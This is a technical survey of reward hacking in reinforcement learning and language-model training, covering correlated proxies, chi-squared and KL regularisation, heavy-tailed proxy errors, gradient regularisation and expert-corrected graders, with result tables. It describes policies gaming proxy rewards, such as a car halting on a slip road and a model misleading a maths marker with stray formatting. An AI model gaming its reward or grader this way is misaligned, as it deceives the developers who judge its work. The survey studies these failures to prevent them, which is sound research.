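Almost every proxy is hackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw and colleagues start their definition from how designers choose proxies. A traffic engineer might reward average speed because higher speeds are correlated with shorter journeys in ordinary traffic. The engineer is thinking of ordinary driving and hasn't considered what else could raise the average.

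Let $\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}$ be the occupancy measure of the reference policy and $\bar J(\pi,R)$ the average reward under a policy's occupancy measure, which is its return multiplied by $1-\gamma$. A proxy is *$r$-correlated* with the true reward if $r$ is positive and

$$r=\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\frac{\tilde R-\bar J(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}},\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}\cdot\frac{R-\bar J(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}},R)}{\sigma_R}\right]$$

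Here $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ and $\sigma_R$ are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the reference policy. This is the ordinary correlation coefficient, computed over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. The two rewards may differ by any amount outside those states and actions. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true return than the reference policy.

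Requiring a positive correlation rules out absurd proxies, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. But the threshold is lenient, so a policy that doubles its proxy return without changing its true return doesn't count as hacking, although it would under the broader definition used so far.

A learned reward can meet the definition too. If its mean squared error on the reference policy's behaviour is at most 20% of the true reward's variance, the correlation is at least 0.8.

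The definition works badly for very sparse rewards. If the reference policy never earns any true reward, $\sigma_R$ is zero and the correlation is undefined. In the ten-room maze, the bonus for correct doors leads a forward-moving robot straight to the exit. Yet if the reference policy guesses blindly, the correlation between the bonus and the true reward over the steps that policy takes is only about 0.0015, because nearly all the correct doors it finds are in the first few rooms, where the true reward is zero.

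### A lower bound on the true return

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if the proxy is $r$-correlated, and the new policy $\pi$ never does anything that the reference policy never does, then

$$\frac{\bar J(\pi,R)-\bar J(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}},R)}{\sigma_R}\ge\frac1r\left(\frac{\bar J(\pi,\tilde R)-\bar J(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}},\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\mathrm{ref}})}\right)$$

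The left side is the gain in true return over the reference policy, in standard deviations. The first term in the brackets is the gain in proxy return, in the same kind of unit. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, and it shrinks as the correlation rises. It uses the *chi-squared divergence*:

$$\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_{s,a}\frac{\big(\mu_\pi(s,a)-\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}(s,a)\big)^2}{\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}(s,a)}$$

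Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the chi-squared divergence is 1, so the penalty is 0.6. If the proxy return rises by 0.9 standard deviations, the true return rises by at least $(0.9-0.6)/0.8=0.375$. If the proxy return rises by only 0.5, the bound is −0.125, so the true return may have fallen slightly.

The proof rescales both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, then subtracts $r$ times the true reward from the proxy. The remainder has variance $1-r^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving from one occupancy measure to the other changes the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. The remainder therefore contributes at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$ to the gain in proxy return. The rest of the gain is $r$ times the gain in true return.

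A weaker correlation gives a weaker guarantee, despite the factor $1/r$. The gain in proxy return can't exceed $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ standard deviations, so with a divergence of 1 the bound is at most 0.5 for a correlation of 0.8 and 0.15 for a correlation of 0.3. Laidlaw and colleagues also show that for any correlation between 0 and 1, there are tasks where some policy improves both the proxy and true returns but no policy makes the bound positive. On these tasks, maximising the bound only keeps the learner from doing worse than the reference policy.

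### Why chi-squared, and why visits

The chi-squared divergence grows much faster than the KL divergence when the learner does something the reference policy almost never does. Suppose the learner uses an exploit 10% of the time. If the reference policy uses it one time in a thousand, the KL divergence is 0.37 and the chi-squared divergence is 9.8. If the reference policy uses it one time in a million, the KL divergence rises only to 1.06, while the chi-squared divergence rises to about 10,000.

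The guarantee would not hold if the penalty compared actions instead of visits, because nearly identical actions can lead to very different visits. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for a broad family of divergences, including KL and chi-squared, and however the penalty is scaled, there are tasks where a policy gains more proxy return than the penalty subtracts but loses true return.

The two comparisons are the same for a language model that writes one answer per prompt, but Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for models that use tools or hold long conversations.

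### Estimating the divergence with a network

Since visits are hard to measure in a large task, Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the ratio of the two policies' visits with a discriminator that learns to tell their behaviour apart. Their algorithm, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), repeats these steps:

1. The learner and the reference policy each play some episodes.
2. The discriminator trains to guess which policy produced each pair of state and action. If it guesses as well as possible, its odds equal $\mu_\pi(s,a)/\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}(s,a)$.
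3. The program averages these odds over the learner's episodes and subtracts 1, which gives an estimate $\hat\chi^2$ of the divergence.
4. The learner trains with an ordinary algorithm on the adjusted reward

$$R'(s,a)=\tilde R(s,a)-\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{\hat\chi^2}}\left(\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}(s,a)}-1\right)$$

The theorem gives $\lambda=\sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{1-r^2}$. If $\lambda$ is 0.1 and the estimated divergence is 4, the learner loses 0.2 in reward for a pair it visits five times as often as the reference policy does, and gains 0.025 for one it visits half as often. A few extreme odds can dominate both the divergence estimate and the reward, so the program discards the most extreme 1% at each end when it estimates the divergence, and caps the adjustment to the reward.

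### Traffic, lockdowns, insulin and a language model

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the method on tasks with known exploits:

- **Traffic.** A few computer-controlled cars merge onto a motorway among human drivers. The true reward favours short journeys and the proxy is average speed. Trained on the proxy alone, a car stops on the slip road for ever, so the traffic on the motorway never has to slow down. The reference policy imitates a standard model of human driving.
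- **Pandemic.** The policy sets the level of lockdown in a simulated town. The proxy leaves out the political cost. The reference policy imitates a mix of hand-written rules and real governments' strategies.
- **Blood glucose.** The policy doses insulin for simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. The true reward measures risk to health, while the proxy puts the cost of insulin first. The reference policy imitates a standard controller.
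- **Language model.** A model with 1.4 billion parameters trains on scores from a grader with 70 million. A grader with 8 billion parameters stands in for the true reward, and the reference policy is the model before reinforcement learning.

The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using each method's best penalty weight. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

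| Policy | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy reward only | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL limit on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared limit on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| KL limit on visits | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | same as actions |
| Chi-squared limit on visits | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | same as actions |
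| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not trained |

Whether the limit applied to actions or to visits mattered most in the glucose task. A slightly low dose at every step barely changes the action probabilities, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Limits on actions therefore gave no improvement on the reference policy, while the chi-squared limit on visits achieved 86% of the gain available from training on the true reward. In the pandemic task, the chi-squared limit on visits achieved only 11%, and a KL limit on visits to states, ignoring actions, did better (−10.24).

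For the language model, the two divergences gave similar medians, but KL was less reliable. GPT-4o-mini compared the trained models' answers with the reference model's, and the trained models' median win rate was 52.8% with chi-squared and 51.5% with KL. The worst of the five KL runs won only 11.9% of comparisons, while the worst chi-squared run won 52.0%.

All of these results depend on a penalty weight that Laidlaw and colleagues chose by measuring the true return, as *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) points out. A designer who can't measure the true reward couldn't choose the weight this way. In the traffic task, a quarter of the best weight gave a true reward of −54.35 instead of −1.15, nearly as bad as no penalty. A weight 2.5 times the best one gave −1.38, still well above the reference policy. A designer who has to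 guess should therefore guess high. The best weight was 0.2 times $\sigma_{\tilde R}$, which matches the theorem's formula only if the correlation is 0.98.

### A proxy whose errors have heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that a KL limit can fail completely, whether it applies to actions or to visits. They write the proxy as the true reward plus an error. Their result applies to proxies whose scores are *heavy-tailed* under the reference policy, meaning that the probability of a score above $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $x$ grows. For any such proxy, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and a KL divergence from the reference policy arbitrarily close to zero.

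Such a policy behaves almost exactly like the reference policy, but very rarely picks an output with an enormous error. Suppose the error exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^3$, for any $t$ above 1, and this policy raises that probability to $10/t$.

| Threshold $t$ | Probability under the reference policy | Probability under the new policy | Rise in average error | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
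|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $10^{-12}$ | 0.001 | 15 | 0.020 | 1,000,000 |
| 1,000,000 | $10^{-18}$ | 0.00001 | 15 | 0.0003 | 100,000,000 |

As the exploit becomes rarer and more extreme, the rise in proxy reward stays at 15 while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero. If the true reward has light tails, a divergence this small also keeps the true return close to the reference policy's, so the designer gains almost nothing from the higher proxy return.

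A chi-squared limit prevents this. The error in the example has a standard deviation of 0.87, so by the inequality behind the theorem, its average can rise by at most 0.87 if the divergence is at most 1. A rise of 15 needs a divergence of at least 300. This protection requires the error to have a finite standard deviation. With heavier tails, such as a probability of $1/t^2$ of exceeding $t$, the standard deviation is infinite and the correlation is undefined.

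How much this matters in practice is uncertain. Kwa and colleagues prove that these policies exist but acknowledge that training might not find them. A proxy with a fixed maximum, such as a verifier that returns 0 or 1, can't have heavy tails. The team also examined two open reward models for language and found scores consistent with light tails. An automated search for high-scoring text found a string that scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. But the string was so improbable that a policy using it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from the reference policy, and the average score would rise by less than 0.03.

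Light-tailed errors don't guarantee a good outcome either. If the error is independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, the true return of the best policy grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens. But errors are rarely independent of the true reward. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true reward follows a standard normal distribution and the proxy is exact for very good and very bad outputs but noisy for mediocre ones. The highest proxy scores then almost all belong to mediocre outputs with large positive errors. Selecting for ever higher scores brings the average true reward back to zero, its value before selection.

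### What a chi-squared limit rules out

The same strictness blocks rare successes. If the reference policy does something with probability $q$, a policy within a chi-squared divergence of $K$ can do it with probability at most

$$q+\sqrt{K\,q\,(1-q)}$$

Suppose a language model solves a problem once in a million attempts. A chi-squared limit of 1 lets training raise its success rate to about 0.1%, while a KL limit of 1 lets it rise to about 9.5%. The same limits apply if the rare event is an exploit instead of a solution. If a robot starts by guessing blindly, training it to leave the maze in half of its episodes requires a chi-squared limit of at least 262,000, measured over whole episodes.

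The restriction is much milder with a capable reference. If the reference model solves 10% of problems, a chi-squared limit of 1 allows the trained policy to solve up to 40%. The method therefore suits tasks where acceptable behaviour already exists and needs refining. When the true reward is so sparse that the reference policy almost never earns it, training needs another way to find the first successes.

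### Preparing for the worst true reward

Many different true rewards have the same correlation with a given proxy. Liu and colleagues train a policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. Let $g$ be the gain in proxy return over the reference policy, in standard deviations. They show that the gain in true return is then at least

$$r\,g-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2}$$

The change in visits splits into a part that raises the proxy return, of size $g$, and a part that leaves it unchanged, of size $\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2}$. The correlation determines how the first part affects the true return but not how the second does, so in the worst case the second part lowers the true return as much as possible. Some reward with the required correlation attains this worst case, so no better guarantee follows from the correlation alone. With a correlation of 0.8, a divergence of 1 and a proxy gain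 of 0.9, the guaranteed gain is 0.46, compared with 0.375 from the earlier theorem.

Liu and colleagues also found that ORPO's discriminator gets so few updates in each round that it underestimates how unusual some behaviour is. The learned policies therefore still visited states and actions that the reference policy never visits, where the penalty should be infinite. Training the discriminator for longer reduced these visits and improved ORPO's results under the worst-case reward.

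Liu and colleagues' own method had the best worst-case results and remained competitive on the true reward. The worst-case figures exclude episodes that strayed beyond the reference policy's behaviour, where a proxy is least trustworthy, although they report separately how often the policies strayed. The designer also still has to choose a value for the correlation. Liu and colleagues tried several and kept the one with the best worst-case return, 0.3 for traffic and 0.9 for glucose, but they acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose.

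A variant assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed, acceleration and the gap between cars. The designer can then use the worst-case weights to see which features a policy neglects. This variant lost much of its advantage when the true reward included a feature that was absent from training, such as journey time.

### Predicting the loss before training

For language models with a KL penalty, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derive exactly how much true reward the best policy for a proxy gains or loses. If $\beta$ is the penalty weight, then for each prompt the change in average true reward is

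$$\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left(R,\ \frac{e^{\tilde R/\beta}}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{\tilde R/\beta}\big]}\right)$$

This is the covariance, over the reference model's answers, between the true reward and the factor by which training multiplies each answer's probability. Training on the proxy helps if it mostly raises the probability of good answers.

The earlier example with honest work, an exploit and idling shows how the loss depends on the penalty. With the competent reference policy and $\beta=1$, training on the true reward would give a true return of 0.92, while training on the proxy gives 0.80. With $\beta=0.1$, these returns are 1.00 and 0.13. The proxy reward is 1 too high for the exploit and 0.4 too low for honest work. These errors multiply the odds of the exploit against honest work by $e^{1.4/\beta}$ relative to training on the true reward. This factor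 is 4 when $\beta$ is 1 and about 1.2 million when $\beta$ is 0.1. Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe the loss itself as growing exponentially, but with bounded rewards only this factor can, since the loss here can never exceed 1.

The formula uses only the reference model's answers, so a designer who can get true scores for a sample of them can compare proxies without training a model on each one. In the experiments, which used the same reward for training and evaluation, a thousand answers per prompt were usually enough. But a sample can miss a rare exploit. If the reference model uses an exploit once in a thousand answers, a sample of 500 has a 61% chance of containing none. In the earlier example with such an exploit and $\beta=0.05$, a sample that missed it would give an estimated true return near 1, when the actual return is 0.23.

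Monteiro Paes and colleagues also prove that averaging many independently trained reward models removes the errors that differ between them. Shared errors remain, and models built from the same base often have some.

The formulas describe the best possible policy for each penalty, and common training algorithms fell well short of it in the experiments. Sampling many answers and keeping the one with the highest score came close, but at the highest divergences this took almost 10,000 answers per prompt.

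### Flat optima instead of nearby policies

Ackermann and colleagues steer training away from sharp peaks in the proxy reward instead of limiting the distance from a reference policy. They argue that if the true reward varies smoothly between similar answers, a proxy that scores two near-identical answers very differently must be wrong about their difference, so a sharp peak in the proxy is probably an error.

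Gradient regularisation subtracts a multiple of the squared length of the gradient from the training objective. The program estimates the effect of this penalty by computing the gradient, moving the parameters slightly along it and computing the gradient again. In one setup, this raised the time for each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds it took to generate the answers.

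In the clearest test, one language model trained on school maths problems and another marked its answers. The marker had the correct answers, but the model in training could still mislead it with stray brackets and formatting tags. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the test set.

| Model | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
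| 0.5 billion parameters | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

Without a penalty, the larger model lost nearly all its ability to solve problems while its proxy reward rose. The gradient norm also increased as reward hacking began in the smaller model, so it might serve as a warning when nobody can measure the true reward.

Because this method doesn't keep the learner near a reference policy, it can in principle reinforce solutions that were very rare before training. It also gives no lower bound on the true return. The theory assumes continuous actions and a true reward that changes gradually, and Ackermann and colleagues concede that a reward for a single correct answer may break that assumption. Many sparse rewards have this form. They also warn that the method could favour an exploit whose proxy reward is high and flat. Osei's cleaning robot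 may have had such an exploit, because covering dirt with a rug raised the sensor reading every time.

### What the missing true reward costs

Unlike the true reward, a fixed reference policy can't show a learner that the proxy is wrong. The training program also has no way to correct a badly chosen penalty weight, whereas EIPO raises the weight on the true reward whenever the combined policy falls behind.

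The reference policy doesn't improve, whereas a learner trained on the true reward can learn from a proxy learner's successes. A designer could replace the reference policy with the newly trained one, but the correlation between proxy and true reward may not hold for the new policy's behaviour, and checking would require measuring the true reward.

In exchange, a good reference policy offers protection from the first episode, when a true-reward learner may still have a lower bound of zero. But the designer can still be very unsure of the result. For example, with a correlation of 0.8, a chi-squared divergence of 1 and a rise in proxy return of 0.5 standard deviations, the true return may have changed by anything from a fall of 0.12 standard deviations to a rise of 0.92. Further training on the proxy will not show whether it fell or rose, but a few dozen measurements of the true reward under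 the new policy probably would.

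## Scarce expert judgements and cheap learned graders for language models

When the true reward is an expert's judgement of a short story or a research plan, even a few dozen measurements are expensive. A cheaper language model can grade every text instead, but the designer still has to decide how best to use a limited number of expert judgements.

### Where each proxy should stop rising

One use for them is to find out how high a proxy score can go before it stops tracking quality. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, using GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They trained it to continue everyday conversations, using two proxies that compare the model's reply with the one in the original transcript. One measures overlap in wording, and the other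 measures whether the two replies have the same purpose, such as asking a question. For the true reward, they used an average of other measures of text quality and variety instead of human ratings.

When they trained on either proxy alone, without a KL penalty, the true reward rose and then fell. They call the proxy score at the peak a *proxy point*. Because the two scores are correlated, the best combination differed from the two separate peaks. They therefore fitted a surface to the true reward as a function of both scores and took its highest point. In their most successful method, the model stays as close as it can to the original model $\pi_0$ while hitting both targets:

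$$\min_\pi\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J(\pi,\tilde R_i)=\theta_i\;\text{ for each proxy } i$$

This constraint sets a target, $\theta_i$, for each proxy return instead of a floor, so its Lagrange multiplier can become negative. If the target is 0.48 and the policy keeps scoring 0.50, the multiplier falls in every round. Once it drops below zero, the program penalises the policy for scoring higher. These updates use only proxy scores, so the designer needs the true reward only to find the targets.

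The method earned more true reward than ordinary training on a weighted sum of the proxies when both had ten preliminary runs for tuning. It also held up better when training lasted three times as long. Targets 10% higher or lower gave worse results. To avoid the preliminary runs, Moskovitz and colleagues also tried a search that occasionally measures the true reward and adjusts the targets during a single run. The search worked well with far less computation, though they note that the range of sensible targets was small, so it had a fair chance of starting near a good one.

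*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later adapted the approach to a single learned reward model, again using a more trusted model to locate the proxy point. The theory that Moskovitz and colleagues cite guarantees convergence only for the average of the policies over training, not for the final policy. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses convergence of the final policy when each additional objective has a required minimum.

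A fixed target assumes that a given proxy score always corresponds to about the same true reward. Ye and Benton found that the point where quality starts to fall can vary a lot between runs that differ only in their random seed, so a target from one run may be wrong for the next. They check for a decline during the run, then use the expert's feedback to improve the grader.

### Stories, research plans and a stand-in expert

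In the first of two tasks, Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, writes stories of about 1,000 words on a given topic. In the second, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 reads a proposal for AI alignment research and plans the best first experiment. The expert is a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1 for the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 for the plans. It writes a detailed critique of each text and then gives a score out of 100. The proxy is a second copy of the model being trained, and it grades texts using the same instructions as the expert.

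Training directly on the expert's scores raised them by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. Ye and Benton treat these rises as the maximum gain and report what share of it each cheaper method recovers. Longer training made the texts too similar, so Ye and Benton chose by eye when to stop the runs, which makes the maximum partly a matter of judgement.

Training on the unimproved proxy recovered 8% of the gain for stories and 39% for plans, or about 3 and 7 points. Even these figures depend on some help from the expert, because Ye and Benton had the expert score the texts every 50 to 100 training steps, stopped when the scores began to fall, and reported the result from the last check before the drop.

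### Rewriting the grader's instructions

The cheapest way to improve the grader is to change its prompt. For stories, the cycle works as follows:

1. The current model writes new stories, and the expert critiques and scores a sample of them.
2. The expert model writes 20 candidate rubrics, or sets of marking instructions, each based on 10 graded stories.
3. The program tests the rubrics on 800 stories that the expert has scored, and keeps the three that agree best with the expert.
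4. The model trains for 50 steps on the grader's average score under these rubrics.
5. The expert scores 100 new stories. If the scores haven't fallen by a standard deviation or more, training continues from step 4. Otherwise the cycle starts again.

For stories, this recovered up to 35% of the gain with about 3,000 expert judgements, roughly 50 times fewer than direct training used. Nearly all the improvement came from the early rubrics. Most of the judgements were used to test rubrics and check for a decline, not to write the rubrics. Selecting stories for the expert, for example those on which the grader's scores varied most, worked no better than picking them at random.

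For plans, the rubrics didn't help. The same approach also recovered about 35%, with 30 times fewer judgements than direct training, but the unimproved grader had already recovered 39%. Ye and Benton suggest that a more capable model may gain less from explicit marking instructions.

### Training the grader on critiques

The alternative is to fine-tune the grader, which means changing its weights through further training. In the main version, the grader learns to reproduce the expert's complete critique and score. At fixed intervals, the expert grades new texts from the current model and the grader trains on those too. With the smallest budget for stories, the expert graded 3,000 texts at the start and 1,500 more after every 500 training steps. With the largest, it graded 20,000 at the start and 10,000 more after every 800 steps.

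| Training signal | Gain recovered, stories | Gain recovered, plans |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's scores | 100% | 100% |
| Unimproved grader | 8% | 39% |
| Grader with updated prompts | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert judgements | Up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned grader, smaller budgets | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned grader, largest budget | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

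Fine-tuning needs a large first batch of examples. Training the story grader on a small number of examples reduced its agreement with the expert, and agreement improved only with more data and repeated passes over it.

The critiques mattered more than the scores. Ye and Benton trained one story grader to predict only the expert's score, using as many judgements as in the largest budget. In every round, the expert's opinion of the stories began to fall within 200 training steps. They also tried giving the grader only the expert's critique. The grader wrote its own assessment with the critique in view, then trained to produce the same assessment without seeing it. This recovered about 80% of the gain, the same as full gradings did with that amount of data. A human expert might therefore be able to skip the scoring and just explain what is wrong with a text.

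Even with this reduction, the 3,000 judgements behind the story rubrics would take 1,000 hours if an expert needed twenty minutes per text. It is also uncertain how well the results carry over to human experts, whose preferences may be harder for a language model to learn than another model's. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, on two tasks.

### Why a decline is hard to reverse

Ye and Benton check for a decline so often because they found it difficult to undo. The grader also becomes harder to correct as training goes on, so they can't count on correcting it and letting the model learn its way back.

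They measure agreement between the grader and the expert using each text's *advantage*, which here means how far its score is above the average for the same prompt. If a small training step changes each text's probability in proportion to its proxy advantage, then the expert's average score changes by

$$\Delta J_{\text{expert}}\approx\eta\;\mathbb{E}\big[A_{\text{expert}}\,A_{\text{proxy}}\big]$$

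where $\eta$ is the size of the step. Suppose a model writes three kinds of story. The expert scores them 40, 60 and 80, and the grader scores them 70, 90 and 80. If all three are equally common, the expert advantages are −20, 0 and 20, and the proxy advantages are −10, 10 and 0. The average product is about 67, so training on the grader improves the stories at first, even though the grader prefers the wrong kind.

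As training continues, the model stops writing the worst kind of story. The other two kinds have expert advantages of −10 and 10 but proxy advantages of 5 and −5, so the average product is now −50. The grader's scores haven't changed. They were correctly low for the worst kind, but they put the other two in the wrong order, and that is now the only comparison left.

This example may explain part of what Ye and Benton observed. Agreement fell during training, and after 350 steps, new prompts based on fresh feedback generally couldn't restore it to its original level. In later rounds, the grader also gave nearly every story close to the maximum score, even after an update, which left the model little to learn from. If the model has stopped writing good stories altogether, even a perfect grader can't reinforce them.

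Some declines were sudden. The model began to write texts that were incoherent or far too long, and in one run it switched languages. The formula above doesn't predict such collapses because it describes only small steps. When Ye and Benton used it to forecast the expert's score, it mostly predicted a rise, even while the score was falling. Measuring agreement precisely also takes around 1,000 expert judgements, whereas a direct check takes 100.

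Restarting training with a better grader can work. Ye and Benton trained fresh copies of the original model with story graders from successive rounds of fine-tuning. Graders from the second and third rounds recovered the full gain, but the first, which had learned only from the original model's stories, did not. All of them agreed with the expert about equally well on those stories, but agreement fell less for the later graders over several hundred training steps. A grader therefore needs examples of the texts that training will produce, and the designer can get those only by first training a model with an imperfect grader.

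A KL or chi-squared limit keeps the policy near behaviour where the proxy is reliable. Ye and Benton instead keep the proxy reliable as the policy's behaviour changes, and they trained the story writer with no KL penalty. This lets the model move much further from its starting point, but only while experts can keep supplying judgements.

### When cheap judgements reduce the need for expert ones

These experiments show that cheap grades can replace many expert ones, but they don't show when a designer should expect this. *When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?* (Zhu, De Souza and colleagues, 2025) gives conditions under which cheap grades provably help. In its setting, a designer has many comparisons of answers by cheap raters and a few by experts. The goal is to learn the *expert policy* $\pi_E$, the best policy by the experts' standards. Even unlimited cheap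 comparisons can teach a model only the *proxy policy* $\pi_P$, the best policy by the cheap raters' standards.

The cheap comparisons help if these four conditions hold:

1. Both policies group prompts in the same way. Two prompts get the same distribution of answers from one policy exactly when they do from the other.
2. Every distribution of answers that the expert policy gives to some prompt is one that the proxy policy gives to some prompt, though perhaps not the same prompt.
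3. A small number of coordinates, $D$, is enough to describe all these distributions.
4. If the proxy policy answers two prompts similarly, the expert policy does too. The distance between its answers is at most a fixed multiple of the distance between the proxy policy's answers.

Zhu and colleagues give the example of a student doctor and an experienced one. Two young students each report a headache on waking, and both doctors recognise the same complaint in each. The student doctor blames stress and prescribes painkillers, while the experienced doctor orders a blood test, because a headache after lying down can be a sign of something serious. The student doctor groups patients correctly and knows the available treatments, but matches some treatments to the wrong patients.

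Such mistakes take little expert time to correct. Suppose patients describe their symptoms in a million different ways, but both doctors sort the descriptions into the same 50 groups. We can learn the groups from the student doctor's many prescriptions. If the experienced doctor treats everyone in a group alike, 50 expert prescriptions, one per group, are enough to correct all of the student's.

Raters recruited online with no medical training wouldn't meet the conditions. They might give the same advice for a morning headache as for an evening one, even though an expert would treat them differently. A program given only their advice can't determine which patient needs the blood test, so no rule for converting their answers into expert answers can be right for both patients. Collecting more of their ratings wouldn't help, because the ratings don't contain the distinction.

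In their conference presentation, Zhu and colleagues add a numerical example in which the proxy policy prefers the same answers as the expert policy, but less strongly. The expert policy gives three answers probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, while the proxy policy gives them 0.49, 0.31 and 0.20. Raising the proxy policy's probabilities to the fifth power and rescaling them to sum to 1 recovers the expert policy, and the same rule works for every prompt.

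When the conditions hold, Zhu and colleagues prove that the two policies share most of their parts:

$$\pi_P(x)=g\big(f(x)\big),\qquad \pi_E(x)=g\big(h(f(x))\big)$$

The encoder $f$ turns a prompt into a few coordinates, and the decoder $g$ turns coordinates into a distribution over answers. The program learns $f$ and $g$ from the learned grader's comparisons, then freezes them. The expert comparisons train only the adapter $h$, which moves each prompt to the right coordinates.

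The number of expert comparisons that guarantees a given accuracy grows roughly as a large number raised to the power $D$. Without the cheap comparisons, the exponent is the number of coordinates in a general-purpose description of prompts, which is usually much larger. If the large number were 100, an exponent of 2 would give 10,000 and an exponent of 10 would give $10^{20}$. The theorems show only that these amounts of data suffice, so a learner without cheap comparisons might not need the larger amount. The smaller figure also assumes that the program has learned $f$ and $g$ perfectly.

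A designer can't easily verify the conditions, because checking whether experts and cheap raters group prompts alike requires expert answers. Zhu and colleagues recommend using the conditions to decide which raters to recruit. Cheap raters should share the experts' basic training, so that they notice the same differences between cases even if they draw the wrong conclusions.

### Turning the sparse reward into a dense one

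So far, the dense proxy has come from a source other than the true reward, and the designer has used the true reward to correct or restrain it. In *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation*, Sang, Xu and colleagues (2026) instead derive the dense proxy from the true reward. They first train a large teacher model on the sparse true reward, then give the student, a smaller model they want to deploy, a dense reward for behaving like the teacher. Closeness to a policy trained on the true reward is now the student's reward rather than a limit on what it may do to earn reward.

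A small model trained on a very sparse reward may learn too little to be worth following, but a larger one succeeds more often from the start, so it has more successes to learn from. Sang and colleagues ask which model should train on maths and programming problems that have reliable checks. They treat these problems as scarce, though a program can check any number of answers to each one.

Their method, which they call a *sparse-to-dense* principle, has up to four stages:

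1. The teacher trains on the problems, with a reward only for correct answers.
2. The student trains to predict the teacher's next token throughout answers that the teacher has written.
3. The student writes its own answers, and the teacher's probabilities provide a reward for every token.
4. If some problems remain unused, the student trains on them directly with the sparse reward.

*Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* (2026) describes the third stage, known as *on-policy distillation*, as combining dense feedback with practice on the student's own attempts. If $\pi_T$ is the teacher, $\pi_S$ the current student and $s_t$ the text so far, the reward for token $y_t$ is

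$$r_t=\beta\,\ln\frac{\pi_T(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_S(y_t\mid s_t)}$$

With $\beta=1$, the reward for a token is 0.47 if the teacher gives it a probability of 0.8 and the student 0.5. If the teacher gives it 0.1 instead, the reward is −1.61. The average total reward over an answer is $-\beta$ times the student's KL divergence from the teacher, so its maximum is zero, reached only when the two models behave identically. This reward heavily penalises text that the teacher would almost never write, whereas a policy can often keep raising a learned grader's score by writing ever stranger text.

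The second stage first trains the student on the teacher's own answers, which brings the two models close enough for this reward to be informative. If an untrained student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.0001, the reward is −8.5, and a few such tokens can dominate an update.

The main experiments used a 1.7-billion-parameter student, an 8-billion-parameter teacher and about 17,000 maths problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on MATH-500, a standard set of test problems, and on AIME 2024, a harder competition. None of these students went through the optional fourth stage.

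| Training of the student | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Directly on the sparse reward | 75.9 | 19.8 |
| Following the 8B teacher before its training on the sparse reward | 71.5 | 15.0 |
| Following the trained 8B teacher | 79.3 | 25.2 |
| The same, without first learning from the teacher's answers | 77.6 | 23.0 |
| The same, learning only from the teacher's answers | 76.0 | 22.4 |
| Following a trained teacher of the student's own size | 76.5 | 20.6 |

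Following a larger model was worse than direct training unless the larger model had been trained on the true reward. A trained teacher no bigger than the student brought almost no improvement over direct training, but a teacher with 14 billion parameters did slightly worse than the one with 8 billion on both tests. The margins of error (below one point on MATH-500 for these students) cover variation between test problems but not between training runs, so the smaller differences are less certain.

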